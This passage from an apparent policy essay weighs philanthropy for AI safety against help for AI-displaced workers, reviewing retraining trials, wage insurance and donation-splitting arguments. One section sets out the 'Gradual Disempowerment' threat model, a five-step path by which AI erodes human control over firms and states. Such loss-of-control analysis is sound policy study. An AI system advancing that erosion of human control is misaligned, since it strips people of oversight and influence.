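These add up to the $46 billion in the headline. The plan would also create a right to career counselling and undo the work requirements that Congress added to Medicaid and food stamps in 2025. The $46 billion excludes both, so the full cost would be higher. Spread over five years, $46 billion is about $9 billion a year, nearly three times WIOA's core grants. Only Congress could pay for that. A private donor could at most help design, test or promote the plan.

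In *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, Sperling considers the stakes too high to wait and see, and he favours policies that government can expand or shrink as events unfold. Better job centres would be useful even if AI displaced few people, because someone who loses a job needs help whether the cause was AI, a recession or a foreign competitor. Help also takes time to organise, which is another reason to start early. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme for people who lost their jobs to imports, failed to reach many of the workers it was meant for. One lesson Equitable Growth (2026) drew from the programme's history is that help has to arrive quickly and match the scale of the losses.

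Although these arguments are a strong answer to people who want to do nothing, they are weak against funding safety research first, because supporters of safety research can say the same about their own cause, as Coefficient Giving does. Also, if government can expand a programme quickly, it could design and test the programme now and hold back most of the money until the losses appear.

Ira Stoll of the Free Beacon expects Democrats to move on to two years of unemployment benefits, and he quotes an economics textbook on how benefits that end when a person finds work weaken the incentive to look for it. The proposals listed above don't extend unemployment benefits. Wage insurance largely avoids the problem, because it pays only people who have taken a job.

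### Programmes that a funder can test

Courses for displaced workers can be tested. If 400 people apply for 200 places, the provider can draw lots, and a few years later researchers can compare the earnings of those who got in with the earnings of those who didn't. If there is no difference, the funder can stop paying. Raimondo's interview in Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI* presents RAISE US as a bet on experiments before the disruption hits. In the report behind the Upjohn Institute's *Preparing workers for AI* (2025), Michael Horrigan, who heads a research centre on employment, and his co-authors recommend that governments check which programmes are cost-effective and move money towards them. Nobody can test in this way whether safety research has prevented a catastrophe, because a world it saved would look the same as one that was never in danger.

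Testing which programmes work can be worth a lot. Suppose a funder spends $10 million on each of ten programmes. If two return $3 for every dollar and the other eight return 50 cents, the $100 million produces $100 million of benefits. If the funder then learns which two work and moves all the money there, the next $100 million produces $300 million of benefits, provided those two programmes can grow that much.

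That gain depends on whether good programmes exist. If all ten returned 50 cents per dollar, the funder would learn something useful but have no reason to pay for an eleventh. The record so far is discouraging. In a New York Times article reprinted by DT Next, Raimondo herself concedes that many earlier efforts underperformed. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* cites a study of 23 million participants in federal workforce programmes, which found that retraining rarely moved people into jobs less exposed to automation.

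It is also hard to decide when to judge a training programme. According to Tech Policy Press' *Reforms to the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act Could Help Workers*, officials look at how participants are doing a year after training, which encourages providers to push people into the first job available. The article recommends looking at long-term results instead, and cutting off programmes that fail. Leadership Now Project's *Business Plan for America* calls for rapid feedback, which is hard to combine with waiting for long-term results. Five-year earnings for people who finish a course in 2026 won't be known until 2031, and if AI changes office work as fast as advocates fear, the course may be obsolete by then.

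### What the winners owe

AI companies expect to earn money from work that people now do for wages. Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* reports that Anthropic, in the filing for its stock market listing, implied a potential market of $40 trillion a year, derived largely from the pay of the world's knowledge workers. When software replaces a bookkeeper, part of her salary becomes revenue for an AI company and part becomes profit for her employer. If the country as a whole is richer afterwards, those who gained could fully compensate her and still be better off, and on this view they owe her that compensation.

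In The American Prospect, Representative Greg Casar proposes a tax on AI to fund a jobs programme like Franklin Roosevelt's. It would apply to tokens, the units of text in which companies already measure usage, and also to computing power, so companies couldn't avoid it by changing how they count tokens. Casar also wants the tax to slow job losses, but the more AI use it discourages, the less money it would raise. In *AI for the People*, published in The Nation, Representative Ro Khanna of Silicon Valley proposes higher taxes on billionaires and corporations.

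Both men are talking about what government should do. A donor who made her fortune in supermarkets owes the displaced bookkeeper no more than any other citizen does. But the argument has real force for donors whose money comes from AI, as much of the new philanthropic money does. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth consists mostly of its stake in OpenAI, and Guggenheim reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, many about to become very rich, are exploring what to do with their money.

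Even if people who profit from AI owe compensation to the workers it displaces, they don't necessarily have to fund workers first. People who profit from a technology that could kill everyone also have a duty to reduce that danger, and they owe it to far more people. Nor does the duty to compensate workers favour retraining. If a displaced bookkeeper takes a course and earns no more afterwards, nobody has compensated her. Cash or wage insurance would come closer. Companies can also fund retraining while adding to the harm it is supposed to address. Axios points out that companies like Amazon have spent more than $1 billion on retraining while speeding up automation in their warehouses.

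### Unemployment and democracy

Raimondo's father lost his job at 56, after 30 years, when the Bulova watch factory in Providence, Rhode Island, moved its production overseas. She thinks the lack of help for people like him contributed to today's political division, and she fears the same will happen with AI on a larger scale. In *One of the Democratic Party's brightest stars is co-founding a group* (Boak, 2026), she says unemployment could reach a level that "could destabilize our country and our democracy".

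Hubbard and Pardue draw a similar lesson from trade with China. That trade made the United States richer overall, but the government did too little for people who lost manufacturing jobs, and the backlash against globalisation continues. They suspect that opposition to data centres is the start of a similar backlash against AI. This argument can persuade someone who cares little about any one worker's loss, because the political consequences affect everyone.

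The history is better evidence that neglecting displaced workers is dangerous than that training would have prevented the backlash. Trade Adjustment Assistance missed many of the people it was meant for, and Hubbard and Pardue note that strict eligibility rules kept its wage insurance small, so nobody knows what generous help would have done. It is also unclear how much of a backlash a donor should want to prevent. Hubbard and Pardue worry that managing the transition badly could keep the benefits of AI from ever arriving, and Raimondo opposes slowing AI down, but someone who fears losing control of AI might welcome a delay.

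Retraining may be least useful in the scenario Raimondo fears most. If AI can replace human labour across most of the economy, there may be too few jobs to retrain people for. Anthropic warns in *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) that retraining and job matching may then fail to restore full employment, and that governments would have to consider how fast AI spreads. Income support would still help, but only governments could afford it on the scale needed. Raimondo told Boak that she has little hope of bold action from Congress in the next few years, so the effect of a donation to RAISE US on American democracy depends on a pilot succeeding, other states adopting it and Congress eventually paying for it.

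In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say they think AI will transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. They rely on institutions, the established ways in which a society organises knowledge, work and governance, to keep society stable during the change, and think institutions need serious reform to keep doing so. They disagree both with people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and with people who want to protect existing professions from change. For example, they want to speed up clinical trials if these would delay drugs that AI discovers. The same approach to displaced workers would probably mean redesigning job centres and unemployment insurance before buying more places on existing courses.

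Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of defences against AI's risks, including alignment, so their argument does not put workers ahead of safety. They think the most neglected of these defences is resilience, roughly a society's ability to absorb shocks and recover, and they want to make it central. Their new research organisation, STABL, will study labour market disruption and measure how close AI is to automating AI research. If they are right about the pace of change, job losses will lag behind what AI can do, which would give governments more time to prepare and make funding for workers this year somewhat less urgent.

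### Who should set the priorities

Some people would leave the choice to the public. An opinion piece from November 2026, The Business Times' *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally which AI risks*, objects to letting companies decide which risks everyone else must bear. Two American poll results seem to favour workers:

| Source | Share of voters | What they supported | The cost mentioned |
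|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Security Project's *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition*, citing Blue Rose Research | 58% | Making new jobs, and basic needs such as healthcare for displaced workers, government's top priority | Lower profits for American tech companies |
| Economic Security Project's *Five places to start on the AI transition* (2026) | 57% | More government oversight of AI | Slower technological progress |

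These results depend heavily on wording. The first statement combines jobs with healthcare, which is popular for reasons unrelated to AI, and the only cost it mentions falls on tech companies. It also calls this the "top priority" without naming any other priority that would have to give way. The second leaves out the purpose of the oversight, so a voter could support it because she fears for her job, her electricity bill or the survival of humanity. Neither result shows how voters would divide a fixed sum between helping displaced workers and preventing a catastrophe.

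Brookings finds Americans much more pessimistic about AI's economic effects than about its use in science, health care or education. But according to Ramamurti in *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI*, AI as a whole was still a lower-tier concern in Blue Rose's polling, though it was rising faster than any other issue.

Public opinion should matter more to a government than to a private donor, who may do the most good on problems that voters neglect. Public opinion also doesn't reliably favour helping workers first. The Business Times piece raises concerns about both jobs and losing control of AI, and calls for a pause in developing the most advanced models.

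Many advocates for workers care more about who decides how AI enters the workplace than about polls. Howard and Kubzansky cite a survey in which only 39% of unionised workers and 34% of others believed they could control the future of digital technology at work. They want funders to support organising as well as retraining. As an example to follow, they cite New York's Fashion Workers Act, which gives fashion models control over digital replicas of themselves. A nonprofit helped to pass the act with money from the Omidyar Network and the Ford Foundation. Commonplace's *Breaking AI's Black Box* proposes requiring companies with at least 500 employees to consult their workers before introducing AI that affects pay, hours or conditions.

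A donor who puts workers first could reasonably support a new law instead of a training course. A law can protect people before they lose anything, and it covers those who would never sign up for a class. But the donor would have to give up most of the argument that help for workers can be tested in randomized trials, since nobody can randomly choose which workers a state law protects.

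## The case that the two need not compete

Some people see no need to choose between AI safety research and help for displaced workers. One argument is that losing jobs to AI could lead to people losing control of society, which would make protecting workers a kind of safety work. Others think a sensible donor funds both, or point out that the two budgets mostly belong to different people.

### How job losses could lead to a loss of control

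Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty argue in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) that AI safety researchers should treat work as part of their field. They ask governments to modernise unemployment insurance, widen the safety net and offer retraining. They reply to readers who think safety should cover only catastrophes that a catastrophe can also build up slowly, as inequality and insecure work destabilise society. But their evidence mostly concerns harms well short of catastrophe, such as a study that found a 21% drop in freelance job posts for writing and coding after ChatGPT appeared.

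Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, supply the missing link. They start from the idea that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Workers earn about 60% of American GDP and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, so companies depend on people both to make things and to buy them. Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. If AI removes that dependence, Kulveit and colleagues expect control to slip away roughly as follows:

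1. Companies that hand work and decisions to AI outcompete those that don't, so even reluctant managers follow.
2. Wages shrink as a share of national income. Households have less to spend relative to the owners of AI, and companies produce less of what households want.
3. Governments raise more of their revenue from AI profits and less from workers, which gives them less reason to educate people or keep them content.
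4. AI takes over much of policing, defence and administration. Soldiers and officials can refuse an order, but there are now fewer of them, and protests become easier to predict and stop.
5. The companies that gain use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which speeds up all of the above.

This could happen without a plot, even if every AI system did what its owner asked. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably on dividends or state payments but decide very little. In the worse one, they compete with AI for land and energy and can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues consider a permanent loss of human influence an existential catastrophe.

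Their main historical evidence comes from "rentier states", whose governments are funded by oil revenue and so can ignore their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI tokens, makes the same comparison and adds that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries. They better illustrate the milder outcome, since their citizens can live well but can't vote out their rulers. Norway is a counterexample, because it was already a democracy when it found oil and remained one.

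*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI systems, is more optimistic. It expects people to keep the power to vote and regulate AI, and suggests directing redistribution towards those who lose their jobs. Retired people show this can work. Many depend on the state for their income, and politicians court them because they vote. But retired people live in countries that still need workers. Kulveit and colleagues also fear that elections could continue while AI systems write the laws, advise ministers and run the police.

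Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. Every feedback loop in them speeds up the decline, although people who see their position getting worse tend to organise and fight back. Resistance makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely, but it doesn't make the future much safer, because Jedlička thinks the fight itself could be one of the largest disruptions.

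### What retraining could do about it

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have, limiting AI's influence, strengthening democratic control, and studying how a whole society of people and AI systems could keep serving human interests, but they don't mention retraining.

The omission makes sense, because retraining doesn't make people in general harder to replace. A bookkeeper who retrains as a surgical technician regains a wage and some bargaining power, but only if machines can't yet do that job too, which would mean the process hasn't gone far. At most, retraining can slow the process. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and employers to invest less in skills that AI may soon make worthless, which would make the replacement happen sooner. Subsidised courses could offset some of that.

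Income support would help meet people's economic needs, which *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats as part of managing this risk. But it would also make people dependent on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution could therefore give the state more power over its citizens just as they lose their influence on it. *Position* recommends that governments pass the token tax early, before they lose the incentive to do so.

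Owning shares might be safer than receiving payments. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) explains why ownership matters so much if AI does all the work: each person has one brain, so the ability to earn a wage is spread widely, but a few people can own most of the machines. Wider ownership would give people an income that doesn't depend on each year's budget, though this security might not last. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument about England's landed aristocracy, which was rich when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

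A donor who accepts the link between jobs and control therefore has a reason to fund wider ownership, laws that give workers a say, or better measurement, such as tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes. She has little reason to fund courses. She should also doubt some existing safety research, because Kulveit and colleagues think that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough.

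### When a donor should split her money

Even if the two harms were unrelated, a donor might do best by funding both. Most causes have diminishing returns, meaning that each additional million does less good than the one before. Suppose that successive blocks of $10 million do the following amounts of good in two causes:

| Block of $10 million | Cause A | Cause B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 50 |
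| Second | 60 | 30 |
| Third | 35 | 18 |
| Fourth | 20 | 10 |

A donor who gives $40 million to A does 215 units of good. If she moves the last $10 million to B, she loses 20 and gains 50, for a total of 245. Moving another $10 million would lose 35 and gain only 30, so she should stop there.

A donor with $10,000, by contrast, should give it all to one cause, because her gift is too small to use up the best projects in either. If nobody else has given, she should choose A, where the next dollar does twice as much good. If other donors have already put $20 million into A and nothing into B, she should choose B.

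Landsburg (1997), in *Giving your all*, argued to readers of the online magazine Slate that a small donor should give everything to one cause. *The one charity theorem* gives an informal proof. Within a small enough budget, each dollar given to a cause does almost the same amount of good as the last, so the best plan is to give every dollar to the cause where it does the most. This holds even if the donor is unsure which cause is better, since she can use her best estimate. *Dialogue on donation splitting* describes a possible exception, a charity whose best programme needs only $50,000, but safety research and help for workers are both far larger.

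Many people feel that splitting donations is safer. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, replies that people may be cautious with their own welfare, but should aim for the greatest expected benefit when the welfare is someone else's. Others worry about what would happen if every donor chose the same charity. According to Giving What We Can's *Should you only donate to one charity*, later donors would give elsewhere once the first charity had all the money it could use.

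The argument assumes that the donor's only aim is to do the most good. If she also thinks she owes displaced workers compensation because her money comes from AI, she could reasonably compensate them first and give the rest to safety research.

### Worldview diversification

Large funders have more reason to split their giving. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, found several worldviews plausible and decided to put significant money behind each, a policy its co-founder Holden Karnofsky explained in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). A worldview here is a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving, such as the belief that future people matter enormously or that chickens matter nearly as much as humans.

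Karnofsky guessed that in fields such as AI risk, once the best opportunities had funding, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a unit of money does 5 units of good in the best one and 1 unit in each of the others. A funder with ten units of money who spreads them evenly does 5 + 9 = 14 units of good. At that rate, putting all ten into the best worldview does only 5 × 2 = 10 units of good.

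With two causes, the gain from splitting is much smaller. If the same rule holds at every scale and one cause is five times as good as the other, the best split is ten to one in favor of the better cause. That does about 7% more good than giving everything to the better cause, while an even split does about 3% less. Karnofsky accepts that diminishing returns probably can't justify splitting if one cause is orders of magnitude better than the rest, as some supporters of safety research believe theirs is.

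Another of Karnofsky's arguments doesn't require comparing the causes on one scale. He imagines people with different values making a deal before they know which of them will be rich. They might agree that whoever gets most of the money will fund some of everyone's favourite causes. The rich person would lose about half the good she could have done by her own standards, but the others would gain far more by theirs.

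In 2018, Open Philanthropy expected to give at least half its money to worldviews focused on the long-term future and about 10% to straightforward charity, mostly through GiveWell. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* now lists four worldviews, which focus on global health and wellbeing, catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and animals.

Help for displaced Americans doesn't fit easily into any of these, because the health and wellbeing worldview often focuses on the world's poorest people. The closest match is a 2026 call for proposals worth $10 million to $30 million. According to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity*, it covers help for low- and middle-income countries facing labour-market disruption, along with several health topics. Coefficient's approach therefore supports pairing safety research with malaria nets more than pairing it with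 retraining in Ohio. Coefficient also says that smaller donors can sensibly focus on a single area.

### Where the two budgets meet

Much of the money could not move between the causes. If Coefficient cancelled its grant to Resolution, job centres in Ohio would receive no more money, because Congress sets their budget. Private donors to the two causes also tend to belong to different communities. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff describe the people who fund and study extreme risks as a separate community from the AI ethics movement, although both may worry about labour displacement.

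The two causes compete when one person or organisation controls both budgets. A family with $1 million to give must choose between them, and the OpenAI Foundation has to decide how much to give to its jobs programme and how much to AI resilience. But the foundation's grants so far are a tiny fraction of its assets, so it could increase either programme without cutting the other. Its giving is limited more by how quickly it is willing to spend than by how much it has.

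A large funder can increase its spending on AI safety and on other causes at the same time. While Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments were on course to nearly triple in 2026, it also raised its allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. Its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) calls the GiveWell increase a one-off surge, so this example doesn't show that both budgets can keep growing.

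Governments have enough money for both causes. A year of the National Science Foundation's safety research grants equals about 0.3% of the core grants under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, which funds job training. Lawmakers' time is scarcer, because a committee can hold only so many hearings, and a senator who spends a year on a bill about dangerous AI models has less time for wage insurance.

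*Attention on existential risk from AI*, a forum post from late 2023, looked at what governments did after talk of extinction became common that spring. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Britain's AI Safety Summit was less balanced, as three of its four roundtables on risk were on subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said other international and national efforts were better suited to problems such as mass automation.

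### Whether fear of extinction distracts people from jobs

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants were American in the first and third experiments, and half American and half British in the second. A control group saw no headlines, while everyone else saw five, with short introductions, about existential risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

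Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The one worrying result was in the second study, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third study, with 4,800 people, ratings were 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. Even after reading about extinction, people thought immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses were more likely than existential ones.

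The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from this that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments support a narrower conclusion, because a participant can rate both extinction and job losses nine out of ten, but money a donor gives to one cause can't also go to the other. The participants were also members of the public answering a survey just after reading a few headlines, whereas a foundation's board may hear about one risk for years.

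Concern about jobs might even help safety campaigners. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, reports that people become more concerned about AI when campaigns talk about nearby harms such as job disruption. But someone who starts worrying about AI because of her job may campaign for wage insurance without ever thinking about alignment.

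There is very little evidence about funding. *Attention on existential risk from AI* looked at grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations to three groups that work on AI's current harms. In August 2023, after months of publicity about extinction, Ford gave one of them, the Algorithmic Justice League, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $0.57 million over five years in its 2021 grant. That November, ten American philanthropies said they would give more than $200 million to efforts on current harms.

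Foundations may have planned these grants before the publicity began, and nobody knows what they would have given without it. The three groups also do not provide retraining. No study seems to have tested whether grants for safety research reduce grants for displaced workers, or the reverse. Both kinds of giving grew quickly in 2026, but worry about AI and wealth from AI grew too, so one could still have taken money that would otherwise have gone to the other.

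### Worker programmes as cover

Company money for workers could do harm even if it takes no money from safety research. Brady (2026), in *Two former governors launch a bipartisan coalition*, a column in Fortune, welcomes RAISE US but warns that it "could give cover" to its backers in the AI industry as they disrupt jobs and oppose concrete measures and regulation that would hold them accountable. If a company's gift to a training fund makes lawmakers less willing to regulate the company, workers could lose more from the lack of rules than they gain from the training. Safety could suffer too, if those rules would have covered dangerous models.

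Brady doesn't name a rule that RAISE US has helped to weaken, so this is a risk to watch for. Critics have also accused people who talk about extinction of serving the companies. Nature made that charge in 2023, arguing that such talk hindered regulation of the harm AI was already doing.

The Decoder reports that RAISE US plans to judge its success by whether workers find and keep stable, well-paid jobs. That measure would show whether its programmes work, but not how many jobs its corporate backers are cutting. A donor who shares Brady's concern could give on the condition that the backers publish those numbers.

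## What retraining and job placement achieve for the money

About 70% of recent participants in America's federal job-search and training programmes had a job within a year of leaving. Jacobs and Canedy (2026) cite this figure in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* but warn that it has no control group. Many of these people would have found work without help, and the figure doesn't show how many.

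### Why graduates' success proves little

People who sign up for a course differ from people who don't. They may be more determined, or have a grandparent nearby to look after the children, and the provider may have turned away the weakest applicants. They also tend to sign up after a run of bad months, when their earnings are unusually low and would probably have recovered without the course. Economists call this drop in earnings the Ashenfelter dip.

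Trainees' progress can be a misleading measure of what training achieves. In a trial from the late 1980s, a lottery decided which applicants were offered federal training. Men who got an offer earned about $4,400 in the year they applied and about $8,700 five years later. A provider could truthfully have advertised that its trainees doubled their pay, but nearly all of that increase would have happened anyway. After the same five years, the men who lost the lottery were earning only $300 to $500 a year less, according to GAO's *Job Training Partnership Act* (1996), a report by Congress's auditors.

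Assigning places by lottery solves the problem because it spreads determination and family support evenly across winners and losers. Any gap in earnings must then come from the programme or from chance, and in a large trial chance can explain only small gaps. Evaluators normally compare everyone who won a place, including those who never attended, with everyone who lost. This can understate the gain per trainee. If half the winners attend and each of them gains $1,000 a year, the measured gain is $500 a year per winner. The gap shrinks further if some losers find a course elsewhere.

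When training places aren't assigned by lottery, researchers can match each trainee with someone of similar age, occupation and past earnings who didn't train. This accounts for the differences they have data on, but government files don't record how determined people are. If the trainees were more determined than their matches, the comparison may still overstate the course's effect.

### What the big public programmes achieved

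The lottery that excluded those men was part of a study of the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA), then the main federal training law. Between 1987 and 1989, the study randomly assigned more than 20,000 eligible applicants in 16 areas to two groups, one allowed to enrol and the other barred for 18 months. Training lasted three to four months and cost about $2,400 a person, well over $6,000 in today's money.

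Women with a training place earned $300 to $600 more than the control group in each of the first four years. Men also gained at first. The evaluators found no statistically significant gain for teenagers and other young people who had left school. Education Week (1994) reported that young male dropouts did slightly worse with training than without it.

By the fifth year none of the differences was statistically significant, and GAO concluded that the training had no significant long-term effect. The Department of Labor reasonably objected to judging the programme by a significance test on a single year. Women with a place were still about $400 ahead in year five, much the same as before, so the data were as consistent with a small lasting gain as with no remaining gain. An extra $400 a year on a $2,400 course is a return of about 17% a year for as long as it lasts. Courses this cheap could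 still be worth the money, even though they were unlikely to lift many people out of poverty.

The Workforce Investment Act, or WIA, replaced the JTPA in 1998 and was itself the forerunner of today's WIOA. The Department of Labor paid for a larger and better trial of it, which Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2018) describes. From November 2011 to April 2013, the evaluators divided more than 34,000 job seekers at random into three groups:

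- The core group could use only basic services, such as a job centre's resource room.
- The core-and-intensive group could also get one-to-one help with career planning and job search.
- The full-WIA group could get all of this plus money for training.

The evaluators also chose the 28 local areas at random, so the results apply to the whole country. The JTPA study couldn't offer that.

In the trial, people who could get counselling earned more over the next 30 months than people with core services alone. Adding money for training brought no further gain in that time. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, was too sweeping when it treated the earlier 15-month results as one more failure in decades of ineffective federal programmes, because the counselling that raised earnings came from the same programmes.

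The training result also has two limitations. People without WIA training money could still find a course and pay for it some other way, so the trial measured what federal tuition money adds to good counselling. The follow-up was also short, at 30 months, so someone who spent the first year studying had only 18 months left to make up the lost wages.

In *Can Displaced Labor be Retrained?*, Benjamin Hyman, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, came to a more favourable conclusion about Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme for people who lost their jobs to imports, than its reputation as a failure would suggest. The programme did not allocate help by lottery, but officials assigned each group of laid-off workers to an investigator more or less at random, and some investigators approved far more cases than others. Workers assigned to a lenient investigator were therefore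 more likely to get help, for reasons unrelated to their prospects.

Hyman found that approved workers earned about $50,000 more in total over the following ten years, although the yearly advantage had disappeared by the end. The programme combined retraining with extended unemployment benefits, so nobody can tell from this comparison how much of this large gain came from the courses. Some workers may have used the benefits to wait for a better job.

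### Sectoral training does better

Training for a specific industry has a much stronger record. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2020) reviewed four randomised evaluations with 6,465 participants and found that the programmes raised earnings by 11% to 40% after training.

| Evaluation | Trainees and target jobs | Gain in year 2 | Latest gain measured | Cost per person |
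|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance (four providers) | Low-income adults; IT, health care, transport, manufacturing, environmental clean-up | 14% | 12% in years 6 to 7 | $4,459 to $7,527 above the control group's services |
| Sectoral Employment Impact Study (three providers) | Low-income adults; IT, health care, construction, manufacturing | 29% | Year 2 only | No figure in the review |
| Year Up | Ages 18 to 24; IT and finance | 39% | 40% in year 3 | About $28,000, of which employers paid 59% |
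| Project Quest | Mostly Hispanic women; health care | Slightly negative | 18% in year 9 | About $10,500, plus college costs |

Project Quest, in San Antonio, sends people to community college for one to three years. Its trainees fell behind the control group at first and weren't clearly ahead until year four. An evaluator who stopped at 30 months, as the WIA trial did, would have concluded that the program had failed.

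The WorkAdvance average combines four providers with very different costs and results. Per Scholas, which prepares New Yorkers for IT jobs, was the cheapest of the four at $4,459 and raised earnings by $28,661 over five years. St. Nick's Alliance, which trained people in the same city to clean up contaminated sites, was the most expensive and had little effect on pay.

These programmes mostly move people into better-paid work and do less to raise the number who work. Eighteen months into the Year Up trial, 46% of the treatment group had jobs paying at least $15 an hour, compared with 15% of the control group. Training itself also seems to matter. Two WorkAdvance providers began by trying to place people in jobs straight away and later switched to training them first. Katz and colleagues take the results as a sign, though not proof, that screening and placement alone don't explain the gains.

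For Year Up, the research network J-PAL gives extra earnings of $38,484 over five years and a cost of $23,135 a person. J-PAL calls this a net gain of $1.66 for every dollar spent, but $1.66 is the gain before subtracting the cost. The net gain is 66 cents. (The $28,000 in the table is the direct cost of the programme, and J-PAL doesn't explain the difference.)

A donor might do better than $1.66, because employers pay much of the cost in return for interns. If employers pay 59% of the $28,000, everyone else pays about $11,500, and $38,484 is more than three times that. But this works only if extra donations bring in extra employers. If the number of internships is fixed, a donor has to pay the full $28,000 for each added trainee.

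### Why the good programmes may not scale

Federal training vouchers go to around 200,000 people a year and cost about $500 million, or $2,500 per person. Giving all of these people a place on Year Up would cost $4.6 billion, more than all of WIOA's core grants combined.

In all four evaluations, providers screened applicants before the lottery. Depending on the provider, applicants had to pass a drug test, read and do maths at a certain level, and turn up for interviews. The comparison is fair because the control group passed the same screens, but the results apply only to people who would pass. They may not hold for a programme that grows tenfold, which will eventually have to admit people it now turns away.

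A larger programme will also need more employers with good jobs to fill. A few hundred new IT technicians don't affect wages in New York, but tens of thousands would. Katz and colleagues mention this possibility when they discuss why the programmes work. If a provider succeeds by spotting shortages early, the gains should fade as other trainees arrive and end the shortage.

Provider quality also matters. The federal Health Professional Opportunity Grants paid for many different programmes, most of which offered short courses and quick placement in lower-paid health-care jobs. The programmes focused on one industry, as the sectoral model does, but they didn't lead to good jobs. A randomised trial found no detectable earnings gain through year three, and two later trials of similar health-care courses found the same. These results are probably the best available guide to what happens when a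 government tries to copy the sectoral model cheaply.

None of the four evaluations was about mid-career office workers. Year Up takes nobody over 24, and the others recruited mainly low-income adults without degrees. An Ohio payroll clerk who has just lost a $60,000 job has more pay to recover. In WIOA's own records, Jacobs and Canedy find that 66% of people in the programme for disadvantaged adults ended up better off on a measure that combines pay with how routine the work is, compared with 49% of dislocated workers. The share falls with age, from 75% of teenagers to 47% of people in their early sixties. These are before-and-after figures, so they partly reflect how little the disadvantaged adults earned to begin with. Still, the evidence for training is stronger for young people and low-income adults than for mid-career office workers.

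Results are less consistent outside the United States. J-PAL reports mixed success in low- and middle-income countries, where many people work for themselves and good employers are scarce. In rural Bangladesh, training for garment work had no effect on its own, because young people couldn't afford to finish the course or move to where the jobs were. It raised employment and earnings when the programme also gave them cash for living and moving costs.

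### Job placement and the people it pushes aside

Helping people find work is cheap. The WIA programmes in the trial served about 7 million job seekers for about $1.8 billion, according to Mathematica. That is around $260 each, though most got only basic services, and one-to-one counselling costs more. Abt Associates' *How to Help More Americans Get Jobs and Earn More* already rated job-search help valuable at the 15-month point. The WIA trial supports funding counselling over tuition for the same job seekers.

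But a trial of this kind can mislead even when the lottery is perfect. Suppose a town has 200 job seekers, and a charity coaches 100 of them. A year later, 60 of the coached job seekers and 50 of the others have jobs, so the trial shows a gain of ten percentage points. If an identical town with no coaching also has 110 of its 200 job seekers in work, then coaching changed who got the jobs but didn't create any.

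To test whether job placement help comes at other job seekers' expense, Crépon and colleagues ran a trial in France that randomised first across areas and then among young unemployed people within them. They could then compare people who got no help in areas where many others did with people in areas where nobody did. According to Katz and colleagues' summary, much of the gain in places with high unemployment came at other job seekers' expense. There was no such effect where unemployment was low, presumably because better searching filled vacancies that would otherwise have stayed open.

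The WIA trial enrolled people when American unemployment was around 8%, so some of the gain from counselling may have come from taking jobs that other job seekers would have got. The trial's design couldn't show how much. Training could have the same problem. Katz and colleagues think sectoral programmes largely avoid it because they aim at growing industries and teach skills that employers are short of. That is plausible, but none of the four evaluations tested it.

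Job placement can still be worthwhile when it gives someone a job that another applicant would otherwise have got. A donor may care more about a person who has been out of work for a year than about the recent graduate who missed out. But she should lower her estimate of the total benefit, most of all in a downturn that leaves many office workers looking for jobs at once.

### Wage insurance and the value of public money

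Wage insurance can replace half of the pay a displaced worker loses, which gives her a reason to accept a decent job now instead of waiting for one that matches her old salary. Hyman also studied this, with the economists Brian Kovak and Adam Leive. Trade Adjustment Assistance offered wage insurance only to people aged 50 and over, so the economists compared workers on either side of the age limit. Jacobs and Canedy cite the study's finding that wage insurance may raise employment in the short run and total earnings in the long run.

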